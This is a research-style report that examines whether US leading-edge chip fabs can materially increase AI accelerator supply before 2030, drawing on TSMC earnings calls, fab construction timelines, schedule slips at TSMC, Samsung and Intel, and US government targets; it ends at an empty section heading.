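# Whether US leading-edge chip fabs can materially change AI chip supply before 2030

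## What limits the supply of AI chips

An AI accelerator is a processor for training or running AI models. Nearly every accelerator is designed by one company and manufactured by another, called a foundry, as Kevin Zhang, a senior executive at Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), explained in Focus Taiwan's *AI to drive semiconductor growth to US$1.5 trillion by 2030* (2026). TSMC is the largest foundry, and most of its fabs (chip factories) are in Taiwan.

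A growing number of leading-edge chip fabs are in the United States. TSMC's first Arizona fab has been in high-volume production since late 2024, and in July 2026 the company raised its planned Arizona investment by $100 billion, to $265 billion, according to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Intel and Samsung are also building advanced US fabs. Customers are currently asking for more AI chips than the industry can make.

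Whether US fabs can ease the shortage before 2030 depends on how many working accelerators they produce. Only chips shipped by 31 December 2029 count, which excludes wafers still being processed and any future output from fabs still being equipped on that date.

### From design to server

Engineers design each chip for one process node, a generation of manufacturing technology. TSMC's recent nodes, from older to newer, are N5, N4, N3, N2, A16 and A14; Intel's newest are 18A and 14A. These names identify generations and do not give the size of every feature, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. "Leading edge" covers the 5-nanometre class (N5 and N4) and everything newer. Current AI chips are made on these processes.

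Customers cannot easily move a chip design from one foundry to another. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, estimated in TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that customers need two to three years to prepare a product for an advanced process. Production then takes another one to two years to reach full volume. On that timetable, most accelerators produced in 2029 will come from processes that customers are already designing for.

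In a fab, machines build transistors and wiring layer by layer on wafers, which are silicon discs 12 inches (30 cm) across. The usual measure of a fab's capacity is wafer starts per month, the number of wafers it begins processing each month. A leading-edge wafer takes months to finish, so wafers started late in 2029 won't be finished before 2030.

Each wafer carries many copies of the same circuit. Manufacturers test every copy, then cut the wafer into individual pieces called dies. Yield is the share of dies that work well enough to sell, and on a new process it can start low and take a long time to improve. AI dies are very large, so a wafer holds relatively few of them and a single defect wastes more silicon than it would on a phone chip.

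To make an accelerator, a working logic die must be joined to memory placed right beside it, a step called advanced packaging. In TSMC's main method, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), logic dies and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring. According to Wang in *TSMC expects global chip revenue to hit US$1.5tn*, the generation that entered volume production in 2026 has room for 12 HBM stacks on an interposer 5.5 times the size of a reticle, the largest field a lithography machine can print in one exposure. TSMC hopes to reach 14 reticles and 24 stacks by 2029. TSMC puts the yield of CoWoS packaging at 98%. Packaging failures are expensive because they waste both good dies and good memory.

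Server makers then mount the finished accelerators in racks with ordinary processors (CPUs), network chips, power supplies and cooling, and data centres need enough electricity to run them. Any of these can run short. An analyst on TSMC's October 2026 call listed HBM, the ABF material in package substrates, advanced packaging, lasers for networking, power and money as possible constraints (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*, Chinese-language transcript).

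### The scarcest stage sets the total

An accelerator needs all of its parts at once. Output over a year therefore equals the output of the scarcest stage. Write L for the number of accelerators that the available logic dies would allow, P for the number that packaging lines could assemble, M for the number that the memory supply would equip, and S for the number that server makers could install. Then:

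accelerators in service = min(L, P, M, S)

As a hypothetical example, if there are enough logic dies for 10 million accelerators, packaging for 8 million, memory for 9 million, and plenty of servers, the world gets 8 million accelerators. A new fab that makes dies for another million would not change that total, and the extra dies would sit in storage. If the logic and packaging figures were swapped, so that logic dies were the scarcest item at 8 million, the same fab would add a million accelerators. A second fab of the same size would add none, because memory would then limit the total to 9 million.

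The number of wafers made in the US therefore cannot, on its own, show how much US fabs will change AI chip supply. An extra wafer can increase supply a great deal or not at all, depending on which stage of production is scarcest in the year it arrives.

L also depends on how TSMC divides its wafers among products. Phones, cars, CPUs and the base dies of HBM stacks use the same 3-nanometre wafers as accelerators, according to TSMC's April call, *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). AI accelerators brought in a high-teens percentage of TSMC's $122 billion of revenue in 2025, or around $21–23 billion. In principle, the company could make many more accelerators in its existing fabs by making fewer phone chips. Wei says that TSMC does not "play favorites among our customers", though he also said in July that it works with them to balance the supply of CPUs,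 graphics processors and other accelerators. A new fab anywhere eases the competition for wafers a little, even if it never makes an AI chip.

### How short supply is in late 2026

TSMC has discussed the shortage regularly on its quarterly calls with investors. The table lists the company's forecasts and remarks through the year. The October row draws on 张's transcript and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). The remark on supply in that row comes from a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, *駁泡沫論 魏哲家：AI需求無降溫跡象*.

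| Call | Forecast of 2026 revenue growth, in US dollars | Capital budget for 2026 | Wei on supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | close to 30% | $52–56 billion | capacity "very tight" |
| April | above 30% | towards the top of $52–56 billion | "very tight", with no early relief |
| July | slightly above 40% | $60–64 billion | the gap is "so big" |
| October | about 44% | $60–64 billion | gap still very large |

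In January the cloud companies, which buy most accelerators, told TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck" and that he should solve that first. Three months later Gokul Hariharan, an analyst at JPMorgan, said TSMC's customers were still naming wafers as their biggest constraint, and asked whether supply would also fall short in 2027. Wei answered that a new fab takes two to three years to build and more time to ramp up production, and that he expected supply to stay very tight.

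TSMC had almost no idle capacity by the middle of the year. S&P Global (2026) put its fab utilisation at 96.6% in the second quarter, about four percentage points above analysts' expectations. Wafer shipments were 4.8% higher than expected while average wafer prices were lower than expected, so the extra revenue that quarter came mainly from selling more wafers.

The squeeze is hardest to miss at 3 nanometres. TSMC does not normally add capacity to a node once it has reached its target, and in April it broke with that habit, as TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026) recounts. It now has four new 3-nanometre fabs on its schedule:

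- one in Tainan, Taiwan, with volume production from the first half of 2027;
- the second Arizona fab, from the third quarter of 2027;
- another in Tainan, which it added in October, from the first half of 2028;
- the second fab in Kumamoto, Japan, from 2028.

Arizona is one of four, but its share of the added supply is smaller than that suggests, because TSMC is also converting 5-nanometre tools in Taiwan to 3-nanometre work and processing more wafers on its existing lines. Capacity for the N2 family, the node after 3-nanometre, should more than double in 2027. According to 张's transcript, close to 20 TSMC fabs are under construction worldwide. The article above the transcript puts the figure at "nearly 25 projects", but Wei's breakdown (13 fabs in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad) adds up to 18 or 19.

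Existing fabs seem able to raise output somewhat even when capacity is tight. In January 2026, TSMC called its capacity very tight and expected revenue to grow by close to 30% that year. It now expects about 44%. On 2025 revenue of $122 billion, the difference is about $17 billion, and no fab approved after January could have produced wafers in time to contribute. Some of the increase must reflect a richer mix of products and some must reflect price, but TSMC still found a good deal more output by December. Part of any shortage can therefore ease without new buildings, in Taiwan as much as in Arizona.

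Packaging and chipmaking equipment are also in short supply. In July Wei said that packaging capacity was so tight that it "limits my customers' growth", and he welcomed Intel's rival packaging technology because it would let TSMC sell more wafers. Market leaders rarely welcome a competitor's product, so his comment is good evidence that wafers and packaging were close to being scarce at the same time. TSMC also said in July that it foresaw no bottleneck to its expansion. In October its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, acknowledged that equipment supply was tight, though he said the company had planned for this well ahead with its suppliers.

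### Forecasts of demand to 2029

The most useful forecast to 2029 is TSMC's own, for its revenue from AI accelerators. In October 2025 the company still expected annual growth in the mid-40s per cent through 2029, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Unfazed by NVIDIA GPU Curbs in China* (2025). In January 2026 it raised its forecast for annual growth from 2024 to 2029 to a "mid-to-high-fifties" percentage. Compounded over five years, the revision raises the expected increase in revenue from about 6.4 times (at 45% a year) to nine or ten times (at 55–58%).

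That January figure is still the official one. In July, Wei declined to replace it because the number "continues to increase", and said only that growth would be stronger than before. EconoTimes' *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins* (2026) reports that he told investors in October that "it probably will be higher". The measure excludes server CPUs because TSMC cannot tell which of them go into AI servers. Demand for server CPUs is also rising as AI systems take on longer chains of tasks.

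If accelerator revenue was $21–23 billion in 2025 and grows by 55–58% in each of the next four years, it will reach roughly $120–145 billion in 2029. TSMC's January forecast for the whole company, growth of close to 25% a year from 2024, implies total revenue of around $275 billion in 2029. But revenue should be about $176 billion in 2026, so TSMC could reach the 2029 total even if growth slowed to 16% a year after that. The January forecasts look low, because such a slowdown is hard to reconcile with TSMC's plan to spend significantly more on new capacity in 2026–2028 than in the previous three years.

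This growth rate is an imperfect measure of demand for two reasons. First, it is a forecast of TSMC's sales, which are limited by capacity in a shortage, so it understates demand if demand stays above capacity. Second, it measures revenue, which will grow faster than the number of accelerators because prices rise with each node and packages are getting bigger. For example, a 2029 accelerator with 24 memory stacks will be much larger than a 2026 accelerator with 12. Shares of world output are therefore a safer guide than unit counts.

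TSMC's other published figures are consistent with this. In May it projected that demand for accelerator wafers would rise 11-fold from 2022 to 2026, or about 82% a year, according to The Star's *TSMC says global chip market to hit $1.5 trillion by 2030* (2026). The official forecast to 2029 therefore already assumes slower growth than in the recent past. TSMC expects capacity for N2 and A16 to grow by 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, which would nearly triple it. The Star puts expected growth in CoWoS capacity at more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, and Wang puts it at 90%.

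Broader market forecasts are less helpful. TrendForce reports that TSMC raised its estimate of the whole chip market in 2030 from $1 trillion to more than $1.5 trillion. Zhang expects AI and high-performance computing to make up 55% of it, or about $825 billion, but that figure includes memory, CPUs and much else. According to Wang, Zhang also said that AI inference (running models, as opposed to training them) will drive most of the growth by 2030, whereas training and inference contribute equally in 2026.

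### Why demand could fall short

All of these numbers come from TSMC, which sells the chips but also has to pay for the fabs, so it has a reason to be careful. Asked in January whether AI demand was real, Wei said he was "very nervous about it", because careless spending on this scale would be a disaster for the company. He had spent three or four months asking cloud companies how they used the chips and whether that use was profitable, and was satisfied with their answers.

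Customers' forecasts, added together, overstate demand. Wei said in July that he believed each customer's figure, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". Two chip designers may each plan on winning the same cloud company's order and both book wafers for it. When a supplier rations, buyers who fear getting only part of what they request also have good reason to ask for more. TSMC discounts the total by its own judgement, which Wei admitted might be wrong. The gap between requests and supply is therefore larger than the real shortage, by an unknown amount.

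Electricity is another concern, because chips go unused without powered data centres to house them. Analysts raised this on the January, July and October calls. Wei first answered that the cloud companies had told him they began planning their power supply five or six years ago. By October, TSMC had sent its own team to inspect the construction and power supply of US data centres, and Wei reported good feedback and no orders cut for lack of power, according to 聯合新聞網. This is decent evidence that power won't limit chips shipping in 2027, but much weaker evidence for 2029, because construction has not yet started on many of the data centres those chips would need.

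Buyers' finances could also limit chip orders. Wei checked the finances of the big cloud companies in January and found them "very rich", richer than TSMC. That check did not cover the "lot of new players in the AI industry" he mentioned in July. On the same July call, Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research observed that some of TSMC's direct customers were helping to fund the firms that buy their chips. TSMC has stayed out of such arrangements. Where they exist, part of today's demand depends on chip sellers continuing to finance it, and a tighter market for capital would reduce those orders first.

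Wei expects strong demand "all the way to probably 2029, 2030", but he is "not very sure" whether it will dip along the way. When Hariharan asked in January whether the chip industry could have three to five good years in a row, Wei said he did not know. TSMC is also planning cautiously for 2027 in consumer electronics, where more expensive components and a shaky economy weigh on sales, as 聯合新聞網's *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44% AI 需求強勁、2奈米加速放量* (2026) reports. Weak phone sales would free some leading-edge wafers for AI, although TSMC says sales of the expensive phones it mostly supplies are holding up.

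On this evidence, a shortage through 2027 looks very likely, because the fabs that could end it sooner are not ready and the company with the best view of orders keeps raising its forecasts. A shortage in 2028 and 2029 is less certain. Three of the four new 3-nanometre fabs will have only just started production or still be ramping up in early 2028, but all four should be producing by 2029, alongside much larger N2 capacity. For the shortage to persist, demand would have to keep growing at roughly its present rate. It may well do so, but although the company's last three forecasts were too low, its next could be too high. This uncertainty matters because US fabs will deliver most of their pre-2030 output in 2028 and 2029.

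### Three tests of "material"

Whether US fabs "materially" change AI chip supply depends on what you compare their output with. The three tests below are this report's own, and other people could reasonably choose different ones.

**US-made share** is the percentage of all AI accelerators shipped in 2029 whose logic dies come from US fabs, regardless of where they are packaged. The threshold is 10%, but that choice is arbitrary, so results for 5% and 20% are also shown. The share can rise without any increase in global chip supply because it measures only where the dies are made. It matters most to buyers worried about losing access to Taiwan.

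The **net addition** from US fabs is the number of accelerators the world gains by the end of 2029 because those fabs exist, after subtracting those that TSMC or others would have made elsewhere with the same money, machines and engineers. If a fab in Arizona replaces one that would have been built in Tainan, the US share of production rises but the net addition is close to zero. One way to judge the size of a net addition is by how long supply would take to grow by the same amount without it. With supply growing by 55% a year, that is about six weeks for a net addition of 5%, eleven weeks for 10%, and five months for 20%.

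The last test is the share of unmet demand that the US fabs would fill, which is their net addition divided by the gap between what customers would buy at current prices and what they can get. If customers in 2029 want 20% more accelerators than the world would ship without the US fabs, and those fabs add a net 4%, they would fill a fifth of the gap. Many buyers would call that material, even though 4% sounds small. The gap is hard to measure, because Wei called it "so big" without giving a figure, and padded forecasts inflate any estimate based on customers' requests. The result should therefore be a range calculated from several possible gaps. If demand has fallen to meet supply by 2029, there will be no gap to fill, and additional US wafers would mostly lower prices or leave machines idle at other fabs.

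## From announcement to volume output: the stages and the US record

On TSMC's April 2026 call, Wei said a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. On the July call he gave a figure of more than five years, which also includes developing the process. A fab that copies a process already running in Taiwan skips most of that development, so the April figures are the better guide to Arizona's timeline.

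### The stages in order

An announcement commits a company to very little, and the amount announced doesn't show when a fab will produce wafers. When TSMC added $100 billion to its Arizona plans in July, Wei said the money would probably pay for four or more plants, including packaging. He had a plan for them but no firm schedule, because the pace would depend on the market and on customers. The same $100 billion caused confusion at a groundbreaking ceremony in Phoenix on 4 December, when Wei spoke of an additional $100 billion and President Trump put the new total at $365 billion. TSMC then explained that Wei had meant the July money and that the total was still $265 billion, according to Stein (2026), in *Trump Breaks Ground On Largest Foreign Investment In US History*.

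Companies have broken ground a few months to about a year after announcing a fab. Samsung announced its fab in Taylor, Texas, in November 2021 and started building early in 2022 (Tech Times, *Samsung Taylor Fab Production Confirmed for 2027*, 2026). Intel took eight months in Ohio. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020 and started building in 2021.

During those months the company secures land, water and power and applies for permits. State and local governments issue most US environmental permits, and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues less than 5% of them, according to CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction*. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites a White House finding that air-quality permits take 12 to 18 months for some large projects. The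 EPA has since set a goal of six months. TSMC seems to have needed about six months for its fourth Arizona fab. It was applying for a permit in January 2026, Focus Taiwan reported, and had begun preparing the site by July.

VerWey also warned that a subsidy could cause a much longer delay by triggering a full federal environmental review. Reviews filed between 2010 and 2018 took 4.5 years on average. TSMC, Samsung and Intel had still all broken ground on the first US fabs of this wave by the end of 2022, long before the government finalised their awards under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises US chip factories.

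Next, the chipmaker builds an outer shell and, inside it, a cleanroom, where filters keep dust out of the air and machines hold temperature and humidity steady. This stage takes roughly one and a half to two and a half years. TSMC began building its first Arizona fab in 2021. It received the first tools at an event in 2022 (The Korea Times, *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push*, 2026). The third fab is on a slower timetable of 29 months. TSMC began building it in April 2025, and tools are due in September 2027 (Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026).

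A finished building is often not ready for tools. The company first installs lifts and air handling, then checks that temperature, pressure and humidity stay stable, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US yet*. TSMC completed construction of its second Arizona fab in 2025 but scheduled tool move-in for the second half of 2026. Some of that gap may have been idle time, since the fab was not due to start production until 2028.

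Companies also have a financial reason to delay buying tools. By VerWey's figures, the shell accounts for only 20–40% of the cost of a new fab, so most of the money goes on tools. A company that is unsure of its customers can put up the building, which takes the longest, and postpone the larger expense.

Once tool move-in begins, technicians can install and tune most machines in hours or days. Lithography scanners, which print the circuit patterns, take much longer. A single extreme-ultraviolet scanner, which prints the finest layers, travels in 40 freight containers. Engineers must then get the machines to work together and show that each of the more than 1,000 steps in a leading-edge process gives the same result at the new site. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* cites a Nikkei report that this can take up to a year, and longer for more advanced chips.

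Planned schedules for this stage vary widely. TSMC plans to take nine to twelve months at its second Arizona fab, from move-in around October 2026 to volume production in the third quarter of 2027. Samsung plans about the same at Taylor. Intel began installing tools at Fab 62, its newest Arizona fab, in October 2026 and expects to begin operating it by the end of 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona*, so this stage could take 26 months there. TSMC's first US fab, the only leading-edge one it has finished in the country, took about two years from the first tools to volume production, so nine to twelve months would be a large improvement.

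Customers also have to qualify their own chips. They start with test chips and do much of the design work while the fab is being built. Qualifying a chip in Arizona is easier if it is already in production in Taiwan, because TSMC runs the same process at both sites and the customer mainly has to check that the results match.

Volume production then starts at a small fraction of capacity and rises over a one- to two-year ramp as the company adds tools and raises yield.

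Finally, a leading-edge logic wafer spends three to five months in the fab, by a common rule of thumb. TSMC's accounts provide a loose check. The company held 87 days of inventory in mid-2026, much of it presumably unfinished wafers, and that average includes older processes with fewer steps. The calculations below allow four months in the fab and two more for packaging, testing and delivery.

### How US build times compare with Taiwan's

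The best systematic evidence comes from VerWey, who measured the time from the start of construction to the start of production for 635 fabs built on new sites worldwide between 1990 and 2020. The average was 682 days worldwide, 584 in Japan, 654 in Taiwan and 736 in the Americas.

US fab construction has slowed since the 1990s, which the thirty-year averages don't show. In the 1990s, building a fab took an average of 665 days in the US and 610 in Taiwan, a gap of less than two months. By the 2010s, the US average had risen to 918 days and Taiwan's to 642, a gap of nine months. TrendForce gives 736 days as the US figure, but that number covers all of the Americas over three decades, so it understates how long recent US construction took.

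The number of new US fabs also fell, from 55 in the 1990s to 22 in the 2010s, while Taiwan built 27 in each of those decades. Builders who put up a fab every few months keep experienced crews and suppliers together, but those who build one every few years may have to reassemble them each time. VerWey's data are consistent with this explanation for the gap but can't prove it.

His own explanation puts more weight on permits, but his data support it less than the title of his study suggests. He counts from the start of construction, so a permit that a company needs before it can break ground lengthens the whole project but adds nothing to the 918 days. Permits can explain part of the measured gap only if they hold up work already under way, as some do. CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* describes local officials at the GlobalFoundries site in Malta, New York,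 working out of a trailer in 2022 just to process its construction permits. Permits can also slow a working fab. Intel once obtained a flexible air permit in Oregon that let it make 150 to 200 changes to equipment and processes without applying for each one, which saved it hundreds of business days.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The sample mixes small fabs with large ones and old processes with new, and it leaves out expansions of existing fabs, which TSMC and Samsung often choose. Size affects the comparison because Taiwan built four fabs in those decades with a capacity of 100,000 wafer starts a month or more, while the US built none. Those four took 731 days on average, three months longer than Taiwanese fabs of the 2010s in general. The study also ends before the current wave of US construction.

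More recently, Exyte, an engineering company that builds fabs, put construction time at about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the US, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. That gap is wider than the one VerWey found. Exyte has direct experience building fabs, but it doesn't provide a sample that others can check. Together, the two sources suggest that a US fab takes 40% to 100% longer to build.

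TSMC may be closing the gap. The German technology site Hartware, citing Taiwan's Commercial Times, reported in March 2026 that the company had cut the time needed to build a fab abroad from about six quarters to four or five. The report attributes the gain to experience with local suppliers, regulation and project management. In April, Wei also said that TSMC had learned a lot in Arizona and was much more confident than a year earlier, though he gave no figures.

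But the claim of four or five quarters doesn't fit the Arizona timetable. Hartware also says that the first Arizona fab took up to three years, or twelve quarters, so the original six quarters must refer to something narrower than the whole project. The third fab, which should show the benefit of that experience, will take almost ten quarters from groundbreaking to tool move-in. The second fab is a year ahead of its previous schedule, but its building was already finished, so TSMC gained that year by installing tools earlier. The public dates don't support a figure of four or five quarters from groundbreaking to tool move-in, though TSMC plausibly builds faster in Arizona than it used to.

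### The latest possible start for chips in 2029

Working backwards from 31 December 2029 gives the latest date each stage can begin. If packaging, testing and delivery take two months, the finished wafer has to leave the fab by the end of October 2029. If the wafer spends four months in the fab, production has to begin by the end of June 2029. If a fab needs nine to twelve months from tool move-in to volume production, its tools must start arriving between the end of June and the end of September 2028. And if the building takes 29 months, as expected for the third Arizona fab, the company must have broken ground between the end of January and the end of April 2026.

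Those dates would yield only the first few wafers. To deliver a useful quantity, a fab also needs time to ramp. Suppose that wafer starts rise evenly from zero to full capacity over R months, and that T months pass between the start of volume production and the end of June 2029. The output that arrives in time, measured in months of full-capacity production, is:

T² / 2R, if the ramp is still under way (T ≤ R)

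T − R/2, if the ramp is complete (T > R)

The table applies this to three ramp lengths. It counts wafers and ignores yield, which is usually lower at the start, so it makes fabs that start late look more productive than they would be.

| Volume production begins | 12-month ramp | 18-month ramp | 24-month ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | 18 months | 15 months | 12 months |
| January 2028 | 12 | 9 | 7 |
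| July 2028 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| January 2029 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| July 2029 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Because output depends on the square of the time available, a delay reduces pre-2030 output by a larger share the closer it falls to 2030. With an 18-month ramp, a fab that slips from July 2027 to January 2028 loses 40% of its pre-2030 output, while one that slips from July 2028 to January 2029 loses 75%. A two-quarter error in a forecast date can therefore make the forecast number of chips wrong by a factor of four.

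To deliver even four months' worth of full production before 2030, a fab should be in volume production by July 2028. Its tools would have to start arriving between July and October 2027, and the company would have needed to break ground between February and May 2025. If tool installation and qualification took two years, as they did at TSMC's first Arizona fab, the fab would have needed its tools by July 2026.

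Two of these inputs are uncertain. The 29-month figure comes from a single fab whose tools haven't arrived yet, and "volume production" has no standard definition. Companies may date it from when they start the first wafers or from when they finish them, which could shift the result by about four months. Neither uncertainty is large enough to offset a one-year delay at a fab.

TSMC began its fifth Arizona phase on 4 December 2026. The company has given no production date, according to People News' *台積電赴美新局》川普喊3650億美元、首批1.4奈米美製 台積電揭真實布局*, a Chinese-language report on the ceremony. The next table shows when a fab begun that day would start producing at four different build speeds, and how much of its output would arrive before 2030, assuming an 18-month ramp.

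| Speed of construction | Production begins | Output in time, in months of full capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona's third fab (29 months to tools, then 9–12 to production) | February–May 2030 | none |
| US average in the 2010s (918 days) | June 2029 | almost none |
| Taiwan average in the 2010s (642 days) | September 2028 | just under 3 |
| TSMC's reported best (12–15 months to tools, then 9–12 to production) | September 2028–March 2029 | between 0.4 and just under 3 |

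Companies' estimates are similar. Samsung plans to begin building its second Taylor fab by the end of 2026 and start mass production in 2030, according to Al Bayan's *سامسونج تبدأ بناء مصنعها الثاني في تكساس نهاية 2026*, an Arabic-language report on the company's July earnings call. Intel said in 2024 that a fab typically takes three to five years from groundbreaking. At that pace, a fab begun in December 2026 would take until sometime between December 2029 and December 2031.

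A US fab begun now will therefore add nothing or a negligible amount to AI chip supply before 2030. The permitting law Trump signed on 3 December 2026 won't change this. According to Stein, it speeds up federal permits for energy and infrastructure projects and deals with how data centres connect to the grid. It may help later fabs, but faster permits won't shorten the time needed to build a cleanroom or tune a scanner.

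New spending can still raise output before 2030 if it goes into buildings that already exist or are well under construction. A company with an empty cleanroom has until about mid-2028 to start moving tools in, and a company with a half-full one can add tools even later. For the next two years, tool deliveries will be a better guide to pre-2030 supply than groundbreakings.

### What happened to earlier dates

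These calculations assume that companies keep to their schedules. The table shows how well earlier schedules held for the first fab at each of the three main US sites and for TSMC's second fab.

| Fab | First date for production | Later dates | Actual or current date | Stated causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab (announced 2020) | 2024 | 2025 | last quarter of 2024 | too few skilled workers to install equipment |
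| TSMC Arizona, second fab (announced 2022) | 2026 | 2027–28, then 2028 | third quarter of 2027 | AI demand from US customers, for the move forward |
| Samsung Taylor, first fab (announced 2021) | second half of 2024 | 2025, then second half of 2026 | trial runs in December 2026, full production in early 2027 | no committed customers, low yield, switch of process, late subsidy |
| Intel Ohio, first fab (announced 2022) | 2025 | late 2026, then 2027–28 | 2030–31 | weak demand, slow subsidy, Intel's finances, missing customers |

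TSMC's first Arizona fab began volume production in the last quarter of 2024, the year the company had originally named, despite the fab's reputation for being late. TSMC postponed it by a year in July 2023 but then recovered most of that time.

TSMC first promised its second Arizona fab for 2026, pushed it back to 2028 and has now moved it up to 2027, still about a year behind the original date. IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026) reports that tools are being installed, so the 2027 date is supported by work under way as well as by TSMC's plans.

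Reports of earlier production dates deserve the same caution as the original dates. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Pulls Arizona Third Fab to 2027* (September 2025) repeated a Taiwanese newspaper's claim that the third fab could enter mass production as early as 2027, a year ahead of plan. Tools for the fab are now due in September 2027, which makes mass production that year almost impossible.

Samsung's schedule slipped several times. The company originally planned to start production in the second half of 2024, and full production should now begin early in 2027, more than two years late. As recently as March 2026, a source at a materials supplier said the date kept changing and there was no clear milestone for the start of mass production, according to 魏's *三星2奈米今年接單雖火爆 傳美國泰勒廠量產將延至2027*, a Chinese-language account of a Korean newspaper report. The current schedule looks firmer. Wang (2026),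 in *Samsung's Texas fab may begin trial runs in December*, expected trial runs from mid-December, and on 4 December EconoTimes' *Samsung Sets Taylor Fab 1 Start by End of 2026* (2026) still expected operations to start by the end of the year.

Intel's Ohio site has slipped furthest. The company announced it in January 2022 for production in 2025. In early 2024 it moved completion of the building to late 2026, as WVXU's *Intel announces delay to opening of New Albany plant* (2024) reported, and then to 2027 or 2028. In February 2025 it moved completion to 2030 and the start of operations to 2030 or 2031, so the site will add nothing to supply before 2030. Intel still held to those dates in October 2026, when it installed the first major roof truss, according to Asianet Newsable's *Intel's $28B Ohio Chip Project Hits Construction Milestone After Years Of Delays*.

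### Why the dates moved

Labour was the main reason given for the delay at TSMC's first Arizona fab. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2023 that Arizona had too few workers skilled in installing chip fab equipment, and the company sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to help. The labour shortage caused only a short delay. Labour could matter more from now on because TSMC, Intel and Samsung are all installing tools in the US at the same time, with TSMC and Intel doing so in the same metropolitan area.

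None of the companies gave permits as the main reason for moving a date in the table. Permits probably help explain why US fabs take longer than fabs elsewhere. But they are less likely to explain why a company misses its original schedule, since a company that knows the rules can allow time for permits when it sets that schedule.

The effect of subsidies on delays is harder to judge. Intel's 2024 delay came amid a slow start to CHIPS Act funding, and TrendForce attributes Samsung's slip to 2025 to the lack of a subsidy. Both companies were negotiating with the government then, so they had a reason to link progress to money. Later events suggest that funding was not decisive. Intel announced its longest delay in February 2025, by which time it had received $2.2 billion of the $7.8 billion it was due, according to ABC News' *Intel again pushes back expected opening for semiconductor plant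 in central Ohio*.

A lack of customers explains far more. Construction at Taylor stalled through 2024 and into 2025, and *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined*, from Tom's Hardware, cites reports that blamed both a lack of committed customers and poor yields. In July 2025 Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for chips from Taylor. Nine months later Samsung held a ceremony for the first tools.

Intel's Ohio site still has no such deal. Intel's current chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, slowed the work further in 2025 and said the company had invested too much too soon. In August 2026 Intel described its deadlines as flexible and dependent on customer demand, and the mayor of New Albany said the company had been open about needing customers to keep up the pace, according to WVXU's *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab* (2026). Intel had put more than $5 billion into the site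 by the end of 2025, a small sum compared with what the tools would cost. Postponing the tools sharply reduced Intel's spending for 2025–2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel delays $100 billion Ohio chipmaking site to next decade*.

Customers avoid a process that produces too few working chips, and a foundry without customers has fewer wafers on which to improve the process. Samsung designed Taylor for a 4-nanometre process and then switched to 2 nanometres, which pushed the start back again. Tech Times reports analysts' estimates that about half the chips from Samsung's first 2-nanometre process worked in September 2025, below the roughly 60% needed for a viable business. TSMC avoided this problem in Arizona because it brought in a process that already worked in Taiwan and customers who already used it.

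Four fabs are too few to establish a firm rule, but their delays differ widely. The fabs with customers and a proven process ended up within about a year of their original dates. Samsung's, which at first had neither, is more than two years late, and Intel's is at least five years late. AI chips are in short supply, so TSMC has plenty of customers, and a slip of up to a year is a sensible allowance for its Arizona dates. By the arithmetic above, a one-year slip would remove more than half of what a fab due in early 2028 would deliver before 2030. At Intel and Samsung, each fab's date depends first on whether it has a committed customer.

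### National targets

The US government and the chip industry have published several figures for the country's future share of chipmaking. These figures measure different things, but people often quote them as if they were the same.

In February 2024 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, set a goal for the US to make about 20% of the world's leading-edge logic chips by 2030. If that means output during 2030, the deadlines are one year later than those calculated above. A fab would need to break ground by early 2027 to contribute its first wafers, and by early 2026 to contribute much. The goal therefore depends almost entirely on fabs already under construction. When Raimondo set it, Intel and Samsung both expected to be producing at their new sites well before 2030. Delays since then have made the goal harder to reach.

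In May 2024, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the US trade body, and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) forecast that the US would have 28% of world capacity for logic chips below 10 nanometres in 2032, up from none in 2022. This category is broader than the leading edge because it includes the 7-nanometre class. The forecast also measures capacity, so a fab counts once its tools are in place, even if it has shipped few chips. A fab started as late as 2029 could still add a little to the 2032 figure. Even Intel's first Ohio fab would count if it keeps to its current dates. The forecast is therefore almost no guide to supply before 2030, even if it proves right.

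Howard Lutnick, the current Commerce Secretary, has the most ambitious target. In September 2025 he said he wanted to raise the US share of world chip output from 2% to 40%, and he floated a "50-50 split" of production with Taiwan. TrendForce reports that this would take up to $500 billion and the relocation of much of the supply chain. It is unclear which chips the 40% covers. The SIA and BCG put the US share of all chipmaking capacity at about 10% in 2022, so a starting point of 2% makes sense only if Lutnick meant advanced chips or a similarly narrow category. If he meant advanced logic, 40% would be twice Raimondo's goal, and fabs begun after he spoke could add little output before 2030.

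None of these figures counts AI accelerators separately. A phone processor made in Arizona raises the US share of leading-edge output just as an AI die does.

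## TSMC in Arizona: output fab by fab to 2029

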